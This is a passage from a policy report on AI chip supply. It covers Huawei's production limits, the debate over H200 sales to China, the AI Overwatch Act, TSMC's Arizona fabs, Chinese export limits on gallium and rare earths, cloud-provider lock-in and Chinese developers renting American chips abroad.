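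Shipments may also exceed what China can make by itself. Huawei at first had TSMC make its Ascend chips through other design companies, until the United States ordered TSMC to stop such shipments in late 2024. Chinese companies could also stockpile foreign memory before American controls on it took effect that December. A chip Huawei sells in 2026 may therefore contain parts that the company could not replace.

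SMIC's yields on advanced chips are about half the usual level, which limits how many processors Huawei can get. The House Select Committee on China also concluded that China still could not make the most advanced AI chips at the scale and yield it needed.

High-bandwidth memory is the other limit, and some experts consider it more important. The December 2024 controls also apply to South Korean companies, which make most of this memory. The Congressional Research Service reports that China pressed the United States in 2025 to relax the controls. CXMT leads the Chinese effort to make the memory at home.

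Each AI chip needs both a processor and memory, so the scarcer one limits output. If SMIC could supply processors for 1.5 million chips a year but Huawei could get memory for only 1 million, doubling SMIC's yield would produce no extra chips, while raising the memory supply by half would produce 500,000 more. Nobody outside these companies has published figures good enough to show which part is scarcer now, so forecasts of Chinese output differ widely depending on their assumptions about memory.

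### Should the United States sell?

Supporters of sales argue that a ban removes Huawei's strongest competitor from the Chinese market. Huawei's sales then fund better chips, and its customers write software for Ascend instead of CUDA. Huang has said that the restrictions forced Nvidia to cede a $50 billion market to Huawei. Kessler defended the January rule by saying that licensed sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", meaning the companies and developers who build on American products. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration also argued that the H200 was generations behind the latest technology.

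Opponents of the sales reply, as Allen does about chipmaking tools, that China chose self-sufficiency long before the controls and will replace American chips whatever the United States does. They argue that sales do not slow this effort and only give China more computing power in the meantime. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and witnesses at a House hearing in January 2026 doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI but warned against giving it more access to advanced chips.

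Huawei ships about as much computing power in a year as 879,868 H200s would provide, assuming its shipments are all 910Cs. The 3.4 million H200s that companies asked to sell would provide nearly four years' worth.

The argument that sales to China fund Nvidia's research is weaker than it was in 2022. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, and its licensed sales to China were 2.2% of that. An extra $50 billion a year from China would raise its data-centre revenue by only about 12%. The gain would be smaller if the chips for China used memory or factory capacity that Nvidia could have used for customers elsewhere. Nvidia had a net income of $65.3 billion in a single quarter, so a lack of money is unlikely to be holding back much of its research.

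The remaining question is whether an American chip sold in China replaces a Chinese one. If Huawei had chips it couldn't sell, H200 imports would take orders and experience away from it, as supporters of the sales hope. If buyers already take every chip Huawei can make, imports add to China's total chip supply and do Huawei little harm.

Supply appears to be the constraint for now, judging by prices. An eight-card H200 server was on offer in mainland China for over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) at the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* also reports that Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million of the weaker RTX PRO 5500 cards, mainly for inference. Nvidia expected to make at most 3 million of them for the whole world in 2027. Buyers often order more than they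 need when they expect shortages, so the 6 million may overstate real demand. Still, a market this short of chips could probably absorb both H200s and everything Huawei produced.

This weakens the short-run case for sales but leaves the long-run case open. Huawei's output will grow, and it may eventually have to compete for customers. Developers who had spent the intervening years using Nvidia's software would then be harder for Huawei to win over. But China would have to let the chips in for sales to have that effect.

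### What Beijing's refusal shows

In Arthur's model of competing technologies, buyers return to the leading product as soon as a ban ends. Chinese companies tried to, but their government stopped most of them. This refusal is evidence against the claim that Washington can keep China dependent simply by offering to sell it chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, drew a similar conclusion within days of the H200 announcement, saying that China was "rejecting" the chip and outfoxing the American strategy (recalled in a note to Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

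The refusal fits the claim by opponents of the sales that China will replace American chips anyway, and Chinese officials gave up significant computing power by refusing. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong exist, they could provide as much computing power as Huawei ships in about eight months. But chips in a warehouse don't add to China's computing power, so the sales did less harm than opponents had feared.

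The way Chinese officials rationed imports matters more than the total. They admitted H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and kept inference for domestic suppliers. This is close to the worst mix for the United States, because the imported chips helped Chinese developers a great deal and took few orders from Huawei.

Nobody can tell from China's refusal of the H200 what it would have done without the 2022 ban. The government already wanted self-sufficiency before the ban, but Chinese companies still bought Nvidia's chips freely. By 2026 the United States had banned the H20, allowed it again three months later and taken a share of the revenue. A Chinese official who expected another reversal had good reason to refuse the H200, even if he would have accepted a steady supply in 2021. The controls may therefore have partly caused the refusal, so it does not prove that they made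 no difference.

The refusal may also be a bargaining position. The Congressional Research Service suggested in 2025 that China might be using security complaints about the H20 to press for better chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the House committee published the licences, so both governments still had something to negotiate over. If China later admits the chips in Hong Kong, its refusal in 2026 will look more like a delay than a decision to do without them.

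Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, so the government gave up less by refusing H200s than it would have if H200s had been the only source of advanced chips. Stricter controls on renting and smuggling could therefore make China more willing to import licensed chips, or quicker to replace them.

### The AI Overwatch Act

The licences also renewed an argument over who should approve chip sales. Under the January rule, BIS approves them and can change its policy without asking Congress. House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, which would treat AI chips more like weapons. The committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, with one member voting present.

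The committee's version had two performance thresholds, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Companies would need a licence to sell China chips above the lower threshold, and selling chips above the higher one would be illegal. The higher threshold would keep out Blackwell chips for at least two years. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before granting certain licences, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congress could then block the sale by passing a joint resolution.

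Congress would struggle to use that power, because the president can veto a joint resolution and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. A president who wanted to sell H200s could usually do so, although he would have to defend the sale in public. The ban on Blackwell chips would be stricter, because he could not license them at all while it lasted. Trump has said he opposes selling Blackwells to China, so the ban would change little at first.

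Sacks opposed the bill because it would limit the president's freedom to bargain with China. Representative Darrell Issa, a Republican who voted present, said that "Congress is not a good regulator" and worried that reviews at the end of the process would delay production. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the bill but would have preferred a ban on the H200 as well.

In July Senator Jim Banks placed his version of the act in the Senate's annual defence bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. The House's defence bill had no comparable provisions. A year earlier Banks had tried to attach the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips, but negotiators removed it after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

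This time the provisions got further. Eastland reported on December 4, 2026, that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the final defence bill, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and the Chip Security Act on tracking chips. The ban on Blackwell chips would now last at least 18 months, and the text was also meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely in other countries. Congress had passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures were likely to become law. As of December 4, however, leaders had not released the final text and Congress had not voted on it.

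## Factories and raw materials: moving production after it has concentrated

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design competing AI chips, but TSMC makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. Since about 2020 the United States, the European Union and Japan have offered chipmakers money to build factories there, and the United States has added tariffs. Chipmakers also depend on China for several raw materials, including gallium and rare earths. Japan began trying to reduce that dependence in 2010, so its results show how long such a change can take.

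### How production gathered in Taiwan

Taiwan began in 1976 by licensing chip technology from the American company RCA through a government research institute, ITRI. RCA also trained ITRI's engineers. When Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, founded TSMC in 1987, the government took almost half of the shares and the Dutch company Philips took more than a quarter. Chang decided that TSMC would not sell chips of its own, so customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor.

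American start-ups could now sell a chip without owning a factory, and Nvidia, Qualcomm and Broadcom all grew this way. Older companies followed as plants became more expensive. AMD split off its fabs in 2009 to form GlobalFoundries. In 2014, IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over IBM's chip plants, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up on 7-nanometre chips because of the cost.

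A $20 billion fab that has to earn back its cost in five years must recover $4 billion a year. That is about $11,000 per wafer if it processes 30,000 wafers a month, and about $22,000 if it runs half empty. Few companies sell enough chips to fill such a plant, but a foundry can fill it with orders from many customers.

Suppliers and engineers gathered around the fabs. Taiwan's government opened a science park at Hsinchu in 1980, near ITRI and two universities, and recruited Taiwanese engineers who had worked in the United States. Packaging companies such as ASE also grew on the island. A fab that can get a spare part or a specialist within hours loses less production when something breaks.

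The American share of world chip manufacturing fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020, according to industry figures in the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*. In 2019, Taiwan had 92% of capacity below 10 nanometres and South Korea had the rest, according to the same industry study. These figures are based on where the factories are, so American companies could lead in chip design while the American share of manufacturing shrank.

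### American subsidies and tariffs

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52 billion, including $39 billion for factories. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of the cost of a new chip factory and its machines. TSMC had announced its first advanced American factory two years earlier, so the act can't have caused that decision, although the company expected federal help. TSMC later expanded its plans for Arizona.

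| Date | Planned total | What TSMC planned to build |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two fabs |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants, a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Ten fabs, two packaging plants, a research centre |

IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) reports that the Biden administration finalised a grant of up to $6.6 billion and loans of up to $5 billion for TSMC's first three Arizona fabs in November 2024. The grant covers about 10% of the $65 billion then planned and 2.5% of today's total. The tax credit is worth more. At 25%, it could have returned up to $16 billion of the $65 billion, and Congress raised the rate to 35% in 2025.

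The Trump administration relied more on tariffs. In a January 2026 trade deal, the United States set its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and let Taiwanese companies that build American fabs import some chips free of any special chip tariff, with the amount depending on how much capacity they build. In return, Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion, with another $250 billion to bring over other parts of the supply chain, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

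The department credits this deal for TSMC's latest $100 billion, while TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, credits demand from American customers. Each had reason to favor its own explanation, and both causes probably mattered. Peoplenews' *台積電赴美新局》川普喊3650億美元、首批1.4奈米美製 台積電揭真實布局* reports that Wei joked at a ceremony in Phoenix on December 4, 2026, that he seemed to have to add $100 billion each time he met Trump. Trump then gave the total as $365 billion, and TSMC had to explain that it was still $265 billion.

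There is no firm end date for spending that sum, which equals a little over four years of TSMC's worldwide capital spending at the 2026 rate of $60 billion to $64 billion a year. Most of the construction is still in Taiwan. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) counts 13 chipmaking and packaging plants in development there and five or six abroad.

Without American pressure and money, TSMC would probably have built very little in the United States, since its costs were lower at home and its engineers were already there. It is harder to tell how much each policy contributed. The 2020 plan came before the subsidies, and the last $200 billion came after the grant and during an extraordinary boom. The subsidies may have mattered most in between, when TSMC went from one fab to three.

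Subsidies also affect the choice between American sites. TSMC has told Texas officials that its decision whether to build a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County depends on a property tax abatement, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). If TSMC would otherwise build the same fab in Arizona, the abatement would not increase American output.

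### How far Arizona lags behind Taiwan

| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 5-nanometre family, including N4 | 2020 | Late 2024 |
| 3-nanometre | Late 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| 2-nanometre | Late 2025 | Between 2028 and 2030 |
| A14 (1.4-nanometre) | Planned for 2028 | No date |

The delay was more than four years for the first process, will be nearly five for the second, and could shrink to about three for the third. The law requires some delay. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* explains that Taiwan's parliament passed a law in 2025 that bars TSMC from taking its most advanced process abroad. Trump said in Phoenix that the fifth fab would make the world's first 1.4-nanometre chips, but TSMC has announced no such plan.

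The second fab is also behind its original schedule. TSMC (2022) scheduled 3-nanometre production there for 2026. The date later slipped to 2028, and in January 2026 Wei moved it forward to the second half of 2027, as Focus Taiwan reported. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) describes this as a year ahead of the original forecast, but it is a year ahead only of the revised 2028 date.

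Hartware, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, also reports that TSMC has cut the time it needs to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five. The dates for Arizona don't show faster construction. TSMC started building the first fab in April 2021 and received the first machines 20 months later. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company broke ground on the third fab in April 2025 and expects machines in September 2027, 29 months later. TSMC does expect to shorten the time from the machines' arrival to volume production, from about two years at the first fab to less than one at the second.

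This looks like learning by doing, and it happened inside a company that already had the skill. About half of the 2,200 people at the Arizona site in 2024 had come from Taiwan. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* now puts the workforce at more than 3,500 and yields at a level comparable to Taiwan's. The city has a reason to report good news and presumably got the yield figure from TSMC, but Chen says the fab is also contributing to profits, which would be unlikely if many of its chips were faulty.

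### What the move costs

*台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (吳, 2026) reports that overseas fabs reduced TSMC's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and that the reduction may grow to 3 or 4. TSMC can easily afford this, since its margin was still 67.7% in the second quarter (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

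The figures suggest that production costs much more overseas than in Taiwan. If the fabs in Taiwan have a margin of 69%, the overseas fabs bring in a tenth of all sales, and the average margin is 67%, then the overseas margin must be 49%. Production would then cost 51 cents per dollar of sales overseas, about 65% more than the 31 cents in Taiwan. But TechInsights estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer cost less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan. The two results are compatible if most of the extra cost comes from training staff and starting up plants that are not yet full. In that case the difference should shrink as the site grows, although TSMC expects new production lines to keep raising its overseas costs for some years.

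AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost her company between 5% and 20% more. This hardly matters for AI chips. If a wafer costs $18,000 and contains 30 good processors, the wafer cost per processor is $600. A 20% premium adds $120 to a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Makers of cheap chips could not absorb that increase as easily. The AI boom has therefore made it much easier to move this part of the industry than it would have been in 2020.

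### The steps that stayed in Asia

AI processors made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging in 2026. TSMC plans to offer CoWoS, its main packaging method for AI chips, in Arizona by 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. The American company Amkor aims to start production at its own Arizona packaging plant in early 2028. Most high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips also need, comes from South Korea, so making processors in the United States is not enough to produce complete AI chips there.

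Until the packaging plants open, a blockade of Taiwan would also stop much of Arizona's output of usable AI chips. Chips that need only ordinary packaging would be less affected. The January tariff deal gives companies a reason to package chips in the United States, because a chip that returns from packaging in Taiwan may face a duty of at least 15%.

### Forecasts of the American share

In February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo set a goal of making about 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips in the United States by 2030. (Logic chips do calculations, unlike memory chips.) That May the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group forecast that the United States would have 28% of world capacity below 10 nanometres by 2032, up from almost none in 2022, while Taiwan would still have 47%. The association represents companies that received the subsidies, so it had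 an interest in predicting success. The forecast came before TSMC added $200 billion to its plans and before Intel postponed its large project in Ohio.

The City of Phoenix says that Arizona will have around 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips once all the announced fabs are complete. This is a share of TSMC's capacity, though some accounts treat it as a share of world output. If TSMC has 85% of the world's capacity for such chips by then, its Arizona fabs will have about 26% of the world total. Intel's and Samsung's American fabs would add to the US share. The Atlantic Council predicted around the start of 2023 that the most advanced chips would continue to be made first in Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC has followed that pattern, but Intel began making chips with its comparable process in Arizona in late 2025.

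Even a minority share of chip capacity outside Taiwan would help in a crisis. Under the formula that gave the cost of losing ASML, a halt in Taiwan's production would multiply the effective price of chips by 1.8 if the rest of the world had 10% of capacity, and by 1.35 if it had 30%. But the formula assumes the remaining fabs keep working, and TSMC's Arizona fabs also depend on its research teams and many of its suppliers in Taiwan.

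### Europe's 20% target

The European Chips Act of 2023 set a target of raising the EU's share of the world chip market, measured by value, from 9.8% in 2022 to 20% by 2030. If the world market doubles in that time, the EU will have to make about four times as much to reach the target.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, judged in April 2025 that the target was very unlikely to be met. It cited the European Commission's own forecast of 11.7% for 2030. The Commission controlled only about €4.5 billion of the €86 billion that the programme was supposed to mobilise, and the rest had to come mainly from national governments and companies. The auditors compared this with the €405 billion that the leading chipmakers had budgeted for investment between 2020 and 2023.

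The largest project then failed when Intel cancelled its planned €30 billion fabs in Magdeburg, Germany, in July 2025, although the government had offered it almost €10 billion. TSMC and three European partners are still building a €10 billion fab in Dresden, which should open in 2027 and will make 12- to 28-nanometre chips. Car and machine makers need these chips, so the plant may be a sensible investment, but it won't reduce Europe's dependence on Taiwan for AI processors.

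Intel withdrew because it was short of money and customers, and a larger subsidy might not have kept it. Europe also has few companies that design leading-edge processors, whereas TSMC's largest customers are American. Foundries have more reason to build near their customers, and a government cannot easily create those customers.

### Japan and Rapidus

Japan is subsidising both an established foreign chipmaker and a new domestic one. It paid part of the cost of a TSMC fab in Kumamoto, which began production in late 2024, and a second fab there is due to make 3-nanometre chips in 2028, according to 吳. It is also funding Rapidus, which eight Japanese companies founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips with technology from IBM. Rapidus showed its first working test transistors in July 2025 and plans volume production in 2027. By late 2025 the government had planned about 2.9 trillion yen (roughly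 $19 billion) in support. Rapidus has the harder task, because TSMC already has customers and experience from earlier generations, while Rapidus has to raise yields on its first product and find buyers at the same time. Irwin and Klenow found that production experience carries over poorly between generations of memory chips, so TSMC's head start in experience may matter less, but Rapidus will start long after TSMC's 2-nanometre lines have filled with orders.

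### Japan's rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals used in products such as strong magnets, lasers and coatings. China supplied more than 90% of the world's output in 2010. That September, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol ships near disputed islands, China's rare earth shipments to Japan stopped for about two months. China denied having ordered an embargo. It had already cut its export quotas, and prices of some rare earths rose more than tenfold by mid-2011.

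The Japanese government approved about 100 billion yen in 2010 to develop substitutes for rare earths, recycle magnets, build stockpiles and invest in foreign mines. In 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz provided $250 million to Lynas, an Australian miner, in return for long-term supply. Japanese manufacturers also redesigned products to use smaller amounts of rare earths. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade.

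Prices collapsed after 2011 as buyers used less and smugglers evaded the quotas. China dropped the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt that year. Lynas survived partly because its Japanese lenders charged it less interest and gave it more time to repay. Japan therefore had to keep supporting its alternative supplier after the emergency, when buying from China was cheaper again.

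Although Japan's total dependence on China fell to 60%, in the early 2020s it still bought nearly all of its dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures, from China. Lynas produced its first separated dysprosium only in 2025, fifteen years after the boat incident. Some of the decline in total dependence would have happened anyway, since high prices encouraged new mines and substitutes everywhere. But Molycorp's failure suggests that market prices alone would not have kept those mines open.

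### Gallium, germanium and the new rare-earth limits

China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium and around 60% of its germanium. It began requiring export licences for both in August 2023, ten months after the American chip controls. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, a day after the US government tightened its controls on memory and chipmaking tools. China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025.

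Gallium and germanium prices rose sharply, and the price of germanium had more than doubled by the end of 2024. Makers of radio, laser and power chips were the most exposed, because they use gallium compounds as the chip material. AI processors are made mainly of silicon and need very little of either metal, although the optical links between servers use lasers that often contain gallium. American buyers drew on stocks and bought through other countries. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on both metals would reduce American economic output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%.

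Gallium is a weaker chokepoint than EUV lithography. Refiners can recover it from the ore used to make aluminium, and plants in Germany and Hungary did so until low Chinese prices drove them out of the market. New plants would take a few years and need a guaranteed price, but they wouldn't depend on technology that only one company has mastered.

Rare earths are a more serious problem for fabs. Motors in lithography machines contain rare-earth magnets, and yttrium coatings protect the inside of etching machines. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium and dysprosium. In October it announced rules that would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material, and it planned to review exports for advanced chips case by case. In November it suspended those rules for a year, but the April licence requirement stayed,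 and yttrium became scarce outside China.

A fab buys these materials mostly inside machines and parts, so it may not know how much it depends on them. In October 2026 TSMC began preliminary talks with equipment suppliers about machines with fewer rare-earth parts, according to a Reuters report cited by Observer. The timing suggests that stocks and licences had so far protected TSMC from serious shortages, but that TSMC was not confident this protection would last.

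### Spreading factories and keeping them easy to monitor

Moving fabs out of Taiwan protects buyers against a war, blockade or earthquake there. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is about whether governments could still restrain AI development later. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to keep chipmaking in few hands. A small number of fabs make almost all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory. Barnett calls this concentration a "governance asset" and recommends export controls on chipmaking machines to preserve it.

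The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because they depend on different kinds of concentration. A buyer worried about earthquakes cares where the fabs are, while an inspector cares more about how many companies, sites and sets of records there are to check. Ten TSMC fabs in Phoenix would give the world a second large source of advanced chips but add only one campus and no new company to the inspector's list. Rapidus adds both a company and a site, so it makes monitoring slightly harder. Every planned fab of this kind also needs EUV machines, which inspectors could trace through ASML wherever they went.

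Building only in allied countries therefore serves both aims fairly well. But Barnett's minimum condition is stricter, since it requires that machines go only to places likely to accept a future verification system, and a military ally might not qualify. The United States would have to let foreign inspectors, perhaps Chinese ones, check production in Arizona, and neither the CHIPS Act nor the January trade deal commits it to that. A government could attach the condition to a subsidy before the fab opens, while the company still wants the money. TSMC has already finalised its $6.6 billion grant, but most of the planned Arizona fabs are years from production and could still qualify for other support.

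Keeping production among allies also gives only limited protection against war. Fabs in Japan and South Korea are close to Taiwan and might lose shipping or power in the same conflict, while fabs in Arizona and Dresden would not. This approach also does not stop China from building its own supply chain, which would be the hardest part for outsiders to monitor. Export controls on chipmaking machines slow that effort but give China more reason to pursue it.

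Spreading the supply of raw materials, for example by building a gallium or rare earth refinery in Australia or the United States, makes the supply safer without making AI chips harder to track. These materials go into so many products that nobody could count AI chips by following them.

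## Cloud computing: rules made after a few providers had grown large

Most developers who use AI chips rent them from cloud providers, which let customers run programs in their data centres over the internet. Amazon began selling computing this way in 2006, and Google and Microsoft had joined it by 2010. British and European regulators did not try to make it easier to leave these providers until many customers had built on their services for a decade. The United States has instead made use of the market's concentration, and in November 2026 it began using data-centre operators to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy.

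### Who owns the cloud

Amazon took 28% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to the market researcher Synergy Research Group. These figures cover all rented computing, including ordinary websites and databases. The ranking is different for AI computing power alone. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned roughly two-thirds of the world total at the end of 2025, and that Google alone owned about a quarter. Meta and Google use much of their AI computing power themselves rather than renting it out. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

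Amazon's share of the cloud market has fallen by some 5 points in three years, from about a third at the end of 2022. This could have happened with hardly any customers leaving. If the market grows by 30% in a year and a company with 33% of the old spending wins only 20% of the new spending, its share drops to 30% even if it keeps every customer. Changes in market share are therefore poor evidence that existing customers can switch.

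### What keeps customers in place

The best-known obstacle is the egress fee, which a provider charges for moving data out. Amazon's list prices for sending data from its main American data centres over the internet fall as the amount grows. For a store of one petabyte (1,000 terabytes), ignoring a small free allowance, they work out as follows:

| Part of the store | Price per gigabyte | Fee |
|---|---|---|
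| First 10 terabytes | $0.09 | $900 |
| Next 40 terabytes | $0.085 | $3,400 |
| Next 100 terabytes | $0.07 | $7,000 |
| Remaining 850 terabytes | $0.05 | $42,500 |
| Whole store | | $53,800 |

Keeping the same data in Amazon's standard storage costs about $21,600 a month, so the exit fee equals two and a half months of storage charges. Copying it over a 10-gigabit connection takes a little over nine days.

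Since early 2024, all three providers have waived the fee for customers who leave completely. The fee now applies mainly to customers who use two clouds at once. A company that keeps its data with Amazon but sends 100 terabytes a month to another provider's AI chips would pay $7,800 a month, or almost $94,000 a year.

Rewriting software usually costs more than moving data. Each provider sells databases, security tools and AI services that work only in its own cloud, so a program built on them needs changes before it can run elsewhere. If ten engineers earning $200,000 a year need six months for this, the rewrite costs $1 million, nearly 19 times the egress fee. Staff who know one provider's tools also have to learn another's, and they make more mistakes while they do.

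Cloud providers often give large customers a discount for promising to spend a certain amount over several years. A company that has promised $10 million a year and moves $3 million of work to a competitor still owes the original provider the full $10 million. Unless the company has other uses for the original service, the competitor would have to offer its own almost free to win that work before the contract ends.

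Because AI chips are scarce, a customer who has reserved several thousand is reluctant to give them up, but one who needs more has to go wherever they are available. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft's cloud, then agreed in November 2025 to spend $38 billion with Amazon over seven years, without having to give up Microsoft as a supplier.

### British and European attempts to loosen the market

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a long inquiry in July 2025. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The CMA also found that both companies had earned returns above their cost of capital for years. Customers may stay because they are content, but such returns are harder to explain if they could easily leave. The CMA objected to egress fees, technical barriers and Microsoft's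 terms for running its software on competitors' clouds, but not to committed-spend discounts. The inquiry itself changed none of these practices, but the CMA recommended further investigations under a newer law that would let it impose binding rules on Amazon and Microsoft.

The EU acted more directly through its Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025. Providers can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and they normally have 30 days to complete the move. They may charge no more than their own costs for switching, and from January 12, 2027, they may charge nothing. They may still recover the cost of transferring data for customers who use two clouds at the same time. Just before the rules took effect, Google made such transfers free in the EU and Britain.

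These rules deal best with the smallest of the switching costs. In the example above, a ban on egress fees saves the departing customer $53,800 but doesn't reduce the $1 million engineering cost. The Data Act also limits notice periods and requires providers to open their interfaces and help with the move, but these measures don't make two different databases interchangeable. The CMA's figure of under 1% dates from before the Data Act applied, so regulators can use it as a baseline to measure whether switching has risen.

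In November 2025 the European Commission opened inquiries into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, a law on dominant online platforms. It aimed to finish both in about a year. In a third inquiry, planned to take 18 months, the Commission is examining whether the act suits cloud services, since lawmakers wrote it mainly with consumer platforms in mind. Gatekeepers have six months to comply after the Commission names them, so even a decision on schedule could not have bound either company before spring 2027.

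European governments also tried to build alternatives. Germany and France launched Gaia-X in 2020 to connect European providers through common standards, so that customers could combine their services and move between them. It produced rules and labels but no large cloud service of its own, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined it. The French provider Scaleway left in 2021. Seven EU countries later committed €1.2 billion to a joint cloud research and development programme that the Commission approved in 2023. Synergy estimates that American providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, or €1.2 billion about every 11 days.

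According to Synergy, European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has barely moved since. Their revenue tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. The decline in share was well under way before Gaia-X began, and Gaia-X did not reverse it. Some of the demand for European control has meanwhile gone to American providers. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, with its own local management.

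### How Chinese companies rented American chips

The American chip rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted shipments, and renting a chip involves no shipment. A data-centre company in Malaysia could lawfully buy Nvidia servers, and a Chinese developer could send its data and code there over the internet and get the finished model back the same way. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that an October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention computing sold as a service.

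Some of China's strongest developers took advantage of this. A separate Carnegie Endowment (2026) study concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips rented in Southeast Asia. The start-up INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Under the January 2026 policy, those chips could not have been licensed for sale to China. Renting also avoided limits on quantity. Licences for the older H200 reportedly allowed each customer at most 75,000 chips, while *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud customers faced no cap.

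Most of this capacity is in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. Johor has fairly cheap electricity and good access to undersea cables. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* examined the overseas sites tracked by Epoch AI that likely have Chinese tenants, and found that three sites in Johor had about 94% of the total computing power. DayOne operates two of them and Bridge Data Centres operates the third. Officials could therefore learn about most of the tracked capacity from two companies, though such a count would miss smaller sites and hidden tenants.

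Megaspeed is one reason to expect hidden tenants. The Singapore company, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, rents computing in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The affair put the Commerce Department under pressure days before BIS issued its rule.

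### How much does China rent?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group, estimated in October 2026 that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of that year and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* gives the exact shares as 24% and 31%, and places about three-quarters of the rented capacity in Southeast Asia. The table compares these estimates with two from ChinaTalk, the first made in April. Each amount is the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

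| Estimate | Rented abroad | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | not given | 2.8 million | More than a third |
| IFP, for 2026 | About 1 million | 4.6 million | 24% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | not given | About a fifth |
| IFP, for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 31% |

The amounts in the IFP rows come from ServerNews. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, ChinaTalk now thinks China has about 6 million. So the two groups roughly agree on how much China rents and differ more over how much it has at home. Their agreement offers limited reassurance, because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* named remote access and smuggling as the two biggest sources of uncertainty in its April count.

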